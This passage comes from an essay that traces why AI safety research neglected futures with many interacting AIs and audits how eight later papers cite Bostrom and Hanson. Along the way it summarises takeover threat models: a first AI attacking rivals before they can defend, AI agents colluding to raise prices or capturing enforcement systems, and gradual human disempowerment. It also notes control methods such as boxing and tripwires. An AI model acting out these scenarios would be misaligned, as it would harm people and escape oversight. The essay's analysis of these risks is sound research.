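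Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, concluded that Critch's story becomes implausible if people largely solve either alignment or coordination. He guessed that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on alignment, but thought that which subject interested them mattered more. Critch agreed that interest mattered more. He said he objected to almost everyone worried about existential risk working on alignment and almost nobody working on cooperation, but wasn't asking anyone to leave alignment.

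The claim that control research helps whether there is one AI or many doesn't depend on picturing a lone AI, since Christiano and others who made it expected many. It is a stronger reason to do such research than to do little else. Shah reads the story as one in which solving either coordination or alignment would be enough, so working on coordination is also a way to guard against failure on alignment.

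### Little can be done about many AIs

McCluskey got the impression that Bostrom doubted people could do much about the risks of several superhuman AIs. "This seems strange to me," he wrote. He wanted writers on AI risk to examine whether people can influence how several AIs combine into a singleton, and how those AIs would treat less intelligent beings. He also asked how humans could bargain for somewhere to live if the world had many AIs with bad values. Bostrom may never have stated the doubt McCluskey attributed to him. Alexander came much closer to stating it when he wrote that we would be doomed if several rivals reached superintelligence together.

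Some people did look for research to do on multipolar AI. Grace (2015), in *Event*, announced a workshop on the subject, held with Hanson on January 26, a week after her reading group finished Bostrom's chapter. The workshop aimed to identify promising research projects, and AI Impacts published 31, nine of them on safety. One safety project was to check whether Bostrom's control methods, including sealed boxes and tripwires, would still work in a world with many AIs. Others were to find out why companies sell insecure computer systems when they could build secure ones, and whether the methods used to control nuclear and biological weapons could apply to AI.

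Another part of the list included a project to design programs that only enforce deals between two parties. Many competing groups could own these programs and use them to protect property rights. This is a possible answer to the LessWrong readers who thought that only a singleton could enforce rules on competing minds. The list also included a proposal to study past expropriations to learn whether humans could keep their investments while faster minds experienced very long periods of subjective time.

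Many of these research questions are about what would happen more than what to do, but they weaken the claim that nobody could find anything to work on. They also show that people interested in the subject in early 2015 treated it as an open question whether control methods would be useful among many AIs.

*Utopia in the Fog* was fairly optimistic about making progress. Game theory describes agents by their preferences and options, so its results may hold whether the agents are people, emulations or other software. Governments have also regulated dangerous competition before, though never on the scale required here. The essay accepted Alexander's point that preserving what people value would take some kind of singleton. But it added that a singleton in Bostrom's sense need not be a single ruling AI, so people could work toward one by designing institutions.

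He then suggested why so few people did this work. He named only three who had studied such outcomes, Bostrom, Hanson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson, and noted that *Superintelligence* had 319 reviews on Amazon while *The Age of Em* had 30. He compared the popularity of AI safety to an "availability cascade", in which people adopt a simple and striking idea because others have, and because they want to seem up to date. A story about many agents interacting in complicated ways is less catchy than one about a single superintelligence.

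This is a direct accusation of social conformity, but the essayist provided little evidence for it. The gap in Amazon reviews shows that *Superintelligence* was more popular, but it had been out for almost two years longer. To support the accusation, he would have needed examples of researchers who chose their topic because their colleagues had, or who couldn't say why they expected a single AI. The first commenter to disagree with him fit neither description, since that person expected many AIs and gave reasons for working on alignment anyway.

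Critch anticipated the objection that he had no solution. He wrote that he didn't know how to answer people who refused to recognize a problem until they saw a proposed solution, because "Bad things can happen even if you don't know how to stop them." He is right that a danger can exist without a known solution, but a researcher with one career may still sensibly choose a problem they know how to start on. In the thread, Christiano was skeptical of most of the technical work that Critch recommended, and Critch said this skepticism was a major reason he expected the subject to stay neglected for at least another three to five years. He did not say it was neglected because researchers forgot that there could be many AIs.

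### The work can wait

Hanson gave another reason, even though he had spent years describing a world of many AIs. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk of any kind. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and that people usually anticipate problems well only when they have concrete designs to study. He compared asking people to work on AI risk in 2019 to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field for the study of nuclear war.

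Hanson acknowledged that a sudden takeoff would be an exception. If an AI might take over at an unpredictable moment and nobody could influence it afterwards, people would have to prepare in advance. He said that more people had distanced themselves from this scenario over time, but that he hadn't heard many other reasons for starting early.

If Hanson was right, AI safety would attract people who expect a single AI even if nobody in the field discouraged other views. The argument for a sudden takeoff gives people reason both to expect one winner and to start work immediately. Someone who expects slow progress by many competitors may take the dangers seriously but decide to work on them later. The field would then have few people studying multipolar futures because those most likely to do so never joined. This can't be the whole explanation, since Christiano expected gradual change and worked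 on AI safety anyway. The expectation of a century's delay also looks much weaker now than it did in 2019, when waiting seemed less risky.

### Which reasons depend on a lone AI?

The table sorts the reasons by whether someone must picture a lone AI to hold them. It also includes conformity, which *Utopia in the Fog* attributed to others.

| Reason | Does it depend on picturing a lone AI? | Type |
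|---|---|---|
| One project will probably win | No, if the person argues from takeoff speed or government control; yes, if they take a single winner for granted | Argument, or framing when nobody argues for it |
| A multipolar period would be brief | Only if the person assumes that one AI, and not several, will follow | Mixed |
| Control research helps in either case | No; Christiano held it while expecting many AIs | Argument |
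| Little can be done | Partly, when the person thinks only one dominant AI could enforce a solution | Mixed |
| The work can wait | No; it follows from expecting slow progress | Argument |
| Other people in the field work on a single AI | Yes | Framing |

Nobody quoted here said that they chose their own subject to fit in. That is weak evidence that fitting in had no influence, because people seldom give that reason, and those who never thought about many AIs had no reason to explain themselves.

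## Did later research on many interacting AIs build on these texts?

In 2021 Critch expected research on cooperation among AIs to stay neglected for at least another three to five years. By 2025 several groups had published long papers on the dangers of many interacting AIs. The citations in these papers give some idea of how much they drew on Bostrom and Hanson.

The audit below sorts eight later works into three groups. A work builds on the two texts if it uses an idea from the multipolar chapter or *The Age of Em* as a step in its own argument. It mentions them in passing if it cites either book for anything else, such as AI risk in general. It starts over if its argument relies on other literature.

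### Research on interacting systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sorted research by how many people give instructions and how many AI systems receive them. One person with one system is "single/single delegation", and several people with several systems is "multi/multi". They observed that technical work on catastrophic risk had mostly addressed the single/single case, and argued that this case wouldn't last. Once one person can hand important work to a powerful AI, other people will want some control over it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival groups will try to reproduce it.

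Critch and Krueger left open whether anyone had to prepare for this in advance. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFC gases damage the ozone layer. A less hopeful precedent is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs sent the stock market into a sudden plunge. Critch and Krueger thought it wise to work on the problem before the world needed the answers, though they didn't predict which precedent AI would follow.

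ARCHES cites both earlier books, though not for their main ideas about many AIs. Critch and Krueger cite Hanson when they ask whether humanity would count as extinct if only emulations survived, but they then set the question aside. They cite *Superintelligence* on how a dangerous AI might come into use and on races between developers, neither of which is the subject of the multipolar chapter. They also ask readers to imagine that half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster, the speed of a typical em. They give no source, and the match may be a coincidence.

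Six months later, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, asked AI researchers to study how people and machines can find arrangements that benefit them all. They described alignment as mostly a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that serves them, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one, among several parties whose wishes all count. They thought alignment research gave too little priority to bargaining, trust and commitment.

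They also had some evidence of neglect in machine learning generally. They used keywords to sort papers on multi-agent problems into those about common interests, mixed motives and pure conflict, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A program that masters a game of pure conflict, such as chess or two-player poker, has learned nothing about cooperating. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10 to 15 percent of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics.

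Their history of the subject begins with computer simulations in the 1970s and continues through research on auctions, negotiation and disaster response. It mentions ARCHES in a footnote, but neither *Superintelligence* nor *The Age of Em*. Dafoe worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and the acknowledgments thank Bostrom, so they almost certainly knew of *Superintelligence*.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways a group of AIs can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude, for example to raise prices. To demonstrate the first, they trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The American model had learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the Indian model to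 the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Either rule works well if everyone follows it, so testing each model alone would probably have missed the problem.

They call such risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They cite *Superintelligence* on four pages, twice for existential risk in general, once in a section on selection pressures, and once in a section on groups that develop goals none of their members has. The citation on selection pressures may well refer to Bostrom's evolutionary argument, but the bibliography lists only the book as a whole. In a footnote, they point out that developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of copies, which makes the idea of many agents "core to transformative AI". They don't credit Bostrom or Hanson there, though both based their forecasts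 on cheap copying.

The DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues cites neither Bostrom nor Hanson. In one of its examples, an agent collects market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinator writes a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The paper suggests that general intelligence might first appear in a network like this, perhaps unnoticed.

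They credit this idea to Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that very capable AI would more likely consist of many specialized services than of one agent. They also cite a 2019 article that Ben Goertzel co-wrote. Goertzel had already favored this view in his response to *Superintelligence*, so the idea came partly from one of Bostrom's critics.

Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agents in controlled markets, with reputations, monitoring, insurance and limits on how much power any group of agents can gather. They concede that someone must run the central machinery that enforces all this, and that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it. A LessWrong reader raised much the same difficulty in early 2015, objecting that the plan for "citizen units" led back to a singleton.

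### Would several AIs be safer than one?

In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that one AI will end up in charge, and whether several would be safer. They assume that the first powerful AI will attack its potential rivals as soon as it can. In their basic model, it wins if

attack time < lag + defense time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second AI is 15 days behind, and its defense takes 3 days. The defense is ready on day 18, so both survive. If the second AI is 60 days behind, the attack comes before it can do anything.

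They think a world of several AIs would probably be safer. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AI has a 90 percent chance of not sharing them. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would share human values and could form alliances with others. But this assumes that each AI's values are independent of the others'. If the AIs are copies of one model, or are all trained with the same flawed method, they could all fail to share human values.

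Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that prolonged war among AIs could reverse their conclusion. They don't weigh falling wages or the spread of minds that are good at copying themselves, which are Bostrom's main reasons for expecting the same outcome to go badly. They cite *Superintelligence*, but for a passage on page 79 about the difficulties a front-runner faces, 80 pages before the multipolar chapter begins in the hardcover. They asked readers to point out related work they had missed. Leaving out the chapter matters more here than in the other seven works, because the chapter contains a long argument against their view.

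*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, challenges what it calls an "all or nothing" view, in which humanity either fails to align AI and permanently loses control, or succeeds and uses AI to solve everything else. The paper lists other problems that would need attention, including a small group using AI to take power, new weapons, the rights of digital beings, and claims to resources in space.

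Forethought bases its case on growth rates. It estimates that the total research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows roughly 4 percent, and concludes that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Forethought's discussion of the rights of digital minds overlaps with Bostrom's worries about copied workers, but its argument doesn't depend on his chapter.

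### Losing control without a takeover

The later work closest in subject to the multipolar chapter is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI ever tried to seize power. All three serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles, that dependence ends, and anyone who insists on keeping humans involved loses out to competitors. They write that discussions of AI risk have mostly been about deliberate misuse and sudden takeovers, which have motivated most of the work in the field.

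The paper cites both books. It takes from Bostrom the idea of an advanced civilization in which nobody is conscious, and it summarizes Hanson's economy of short-lived copies. It also cites Hanson when explaining why investors would favor AI over human workers, who can't be copied or retrained as quickly. That explanation is a step in the paper's own argument, so the paper barely counts as building on the texts. Its conclusion describes the paper as generalizing earlier work on the economy and culture by other people.

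*Gradual Disempowerment* has already started a literature of its own. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, calls such scenarios "a new class" and contrasts them with conventional accounts, including *Superintelligence*, in which AI rapidly seizes control. This description fits most of the book but not the multipolar chapter, where people lose their wages, and consciousness may disappear, without any AI taking over.

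| Work | Use of the two texts | Claim of neglect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger | Hanson on whether emulations are human; Bostrom on deployment and races | Most work covers one person and one AI | Mentions in passing |
| Dafoe and colleagues | None in their history of the subject | Too little study of mixed motives, bargaining and trust | Starts over |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Bostrom on the front-runner's difficulties | None, but they ask for related work | Mentions in passing |
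| Kulveit and colleagues | Bostrom on a civilization without consciousness; Hanson on copying and the em economy | Most work covers misuse and sudden takeover | Builds on the texts |
| Hammond and colleagues | Bostrom on existential risk, and perhaps on selection | "Underappreciated and understudied" | Mentions in passing |
| Tomašev and colleagues | None | "Far less attention" | Starts over |
| Forethought | None that its main argument depends on | Too much rests on alignment alone | Starts over |
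| *Why do we need social singularity?* | Bostrom as an example of sudden takeover | Gradual scenarios are new | Mentions in passing |

Of the eight later works, one builds on these texts, four mention them in passing, and three develop their ideas without them. Other writers, including Millidge in 2026, give Hanson more credit.

### Following one idea: wages and capital

Totals like these can miss ideas that people used without citing the source. The best one to trace is Bostrom's argument that cheap machine labor would pull down wages and send income to the owners of capital. Hanson developed this argument for ems, and Alexander did so for automated companies.

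Critch and Krueger's 2020 report cites both Bostrom and Hanson, but not where it describes an economy of autonomous corporations much like Alexander's, over which people lose all influence because they have nothing left to offer it. For the loss of jobs, the report cites several writers on automation, including Calum Chace, whose review of *Superintelligence* had skipped the multipolar chapter. For the danger that machines might collectively take control, it cites a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing.

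Critch and Krueger give the example of a business owner who writes a blog to attract customers. Her competitors hire firms that specialize in search rankings, so she hands over first the layout, then the headlines, and finally the writing. They also suggest a remedy, which the multipolar chapter mostly didn't do. They propose looking for "human-compatible equilibria", meaning roles in which nobody gains by replacing the person with a machine, but wonder whether the only such roles are those that pay someone simply for being human.

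Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest recent version of this argument. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI does the work, companies have less reason to make what people want.

People might still get richer for a while. If the economy grew tenfold while the human share of income fell from 100% to 20%, human income would double, but AI systems would direct 80% of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AIs outbid people for necessities. For example, if food and energy prices tripled, the doubled income would buy a third less of both than before.

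They cite a 2018 chapter by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the claim that AI could replace human labor in general, and for the possibility that copyable AI could bring back Malthusian competition and make necessities too expensive for people. Bostrom had argued something very close to this four years earlier, but they credit him for the idea of a civilization without consciousness and not for the economic argument that led up to it.

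Korinek and Stiglitz could have reached their conclusion without Bostrom. Economists have studied for generations how income divides between labor and capital, and Malthus was an economist. But Hanson had published on economic growth with machine intelligence long before 2018, so this branch of economics isn't entirely separate from the two texts.

The recent versions also add to the argument. Kulveit and colleagues point out, in effect, that the redistribution Bostrom suggested depends on governments still having a reason to respond to their citizens. States funded by oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. A state funded by AI profits could become less accountable for the same reason, just as redistribution made its citizens dependent on it.

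Forum writers took up the question of capital separately. L Rudolf L's December 2024 LessWrong essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that once money can buy AI labor in place of human labor, people who already own capital gain power, people without it have little chance of catching up, and institutions have less reason to care about people as workers. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that owners will keep their power. They cite Millidge's view that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

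Seven months after *Gradual Disempowerment*, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presented the wage argument as a flowchart in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and then they can't afford to survive. The flowchart follows one earlier scenario, about the "transition to an AI-dominated economy". That phrase is almost identical to a section heading in *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the scenario is probably Kulveit and colleagues'. If so, the most recent people to make the argument have again been credited with it.

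### What a missing citation means

Most of these omissions are unsurprising, because researchers had studied interacting programs for decades before 2014, and what they know about coordination, bargaining and collusion doesn't come from Bostrom or Hanson. Bostrom's chapter has nothing about two cars that follow different rules of the road, for example. Dafoe and colleagues accurately trace their subject to multi-agent research and game theory.

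Papers closer in subject to the two texts mostly cite them more. Kulveit and colleagues, who write about wages, competition and the loss of human influence, use both, while Tomašev and colleagues, who write about designing markets for software agents, use neither. *The Polarity Problem* is the exception, and ARCHES is a partial one because of its passage on economic displacement. This pattern is evidence against the idea that a framing made the two texts seem irrelevant, since even papers on the same subject should then have ignored them.

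The eight works are also less independent than they look, because several share authors. Krueger co-wrote both ARCHES and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit is one of more than forty people who wrote the report by Hammond and colleagues. That report shares three authors with the paper by Dafoe and colleagues and two with the DeepMind paper. The count of eight therefore partly reflects the citation habits of a few people. The overlap also means that most of the teams included someone likely to have known at least one of the two books.

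*Superintelligence* may have influenced Tomašev and colleagues indirectly, since they cite Hammond and colleagues, who cite the book, but such a link proves little in so small a field. The evidence that Tomašev and colleagues borrowed from Drexler is stronger, because they name him and explain what they took.

The claims of neglect also need some caution. Nearly all of these authors make one, but authors usually have to justify a new paper, and a gap in the literature is the standard justification. Claims that come with an explanation are more useful. Hammond and colleagues say the topic got little attention because groups of advanced AI agents were still rare and researchers hadn't yet solved the simpler problem of making one AI safe. Both reasons could hold even if nobody believed there would be only one AI.

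Critch and Krueger come somewhat closer to describing a framing when they write that it can be tempting to begin with one person and one machine, because that case is simpler and because almost any disaster can be described as an AI failing to do what people wanted. A researcher who thinks this way may never feel that anything is missing. But starting with the simple case is normal scientific practice, and Critch and Krueger object only to stopping there.

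### Did interest rise because takeoff looked slower, or because agents arrived?

If researchers had neglected interacting AIs because they pictured a lone AI, interest should have grown as fewer people expected a fast takeoff. If they had only lacked examples to study, interest should have grown when companies began to deploy large numbers of AI agents.

The early work slightly favors the first explanation. Dafoe and colleagues finished a first draft in August 2019 and ARCHES came out in June 2020, well before agents based on language models were in wide use. In 2019 Christiano argued that a sudden loss of control was unlikely, and Hanson remarked that people had been distancing themselves from the idea of a sudden takeoff. But neither paper gives doubts about a sudden takeoff as its reason. Dafoe and colleagues say the time was right because machine learning had improved so much and had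 already done very well at games of pure conflict. They also wanted to start before society settled into bad conventions for how AIs deal with one another. Critch and Krueger's argument in ARCHES works even if one project develops advanced AI first, since it concerns what other people will do next.

By 2025 the technical papers were citing the deployment of AI agents as the reason to study how they interact. Hammond and colleagues point to agents that already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to military commanders. Tomašev and colleagues call the problem urgent because companies are rapidly deploying agents that can use tools and communicate. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper that Tomašev also led, describes an "ongoing explosion" of such systems and new standards that let them work together. It predicts that an economy of agents will emerge whether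 or not anybody designs one.

In their work on gradual disempowerment, by contrast, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish their scenario from abrupt takeovers and assume no sudden jump in what AI can do. Doubts about a fast takeoff therefore seem to have helped the research on society as a whole, while the spread of agents seems to have helped the research on how AI systems interact.

The two are hard to separate further because both came from the way companies developed and sold language models. Improvement in visible steps made one sudden leap look less likely, and selling access to millions of customers put many AI agents into the world at about the same time. A researcher who took up the subject in 2024 could have been responding to either, and might not know which.

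Takeoff speed is also an imperfect measure of whether someone pictures a lone AI. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the length of the takeoff cancels out because both AIs have to go through it. The outcome depends on how the second AI's lag compares with the time an attack takes, so a person could expect a slow takeoff and still expect one winner. A fast change could also involve many AIs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a better program for coordinating existing agents could suddenly turn a loose network into something with general intelligence.

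We could tell these explanations apart if researchers again expected very fast progress while companies kept deploying agents. Interest in many AIs should then fall if the focus on a lone AI had been holding it down, and continue if the agents were attracting it. Forethought offers an early hint, since it expects an intelligence explosion and still wants people to prepare for much more than the alignment of one system. However, its list of things to prepare for is more about what people might do with AI than about competition among AIs.
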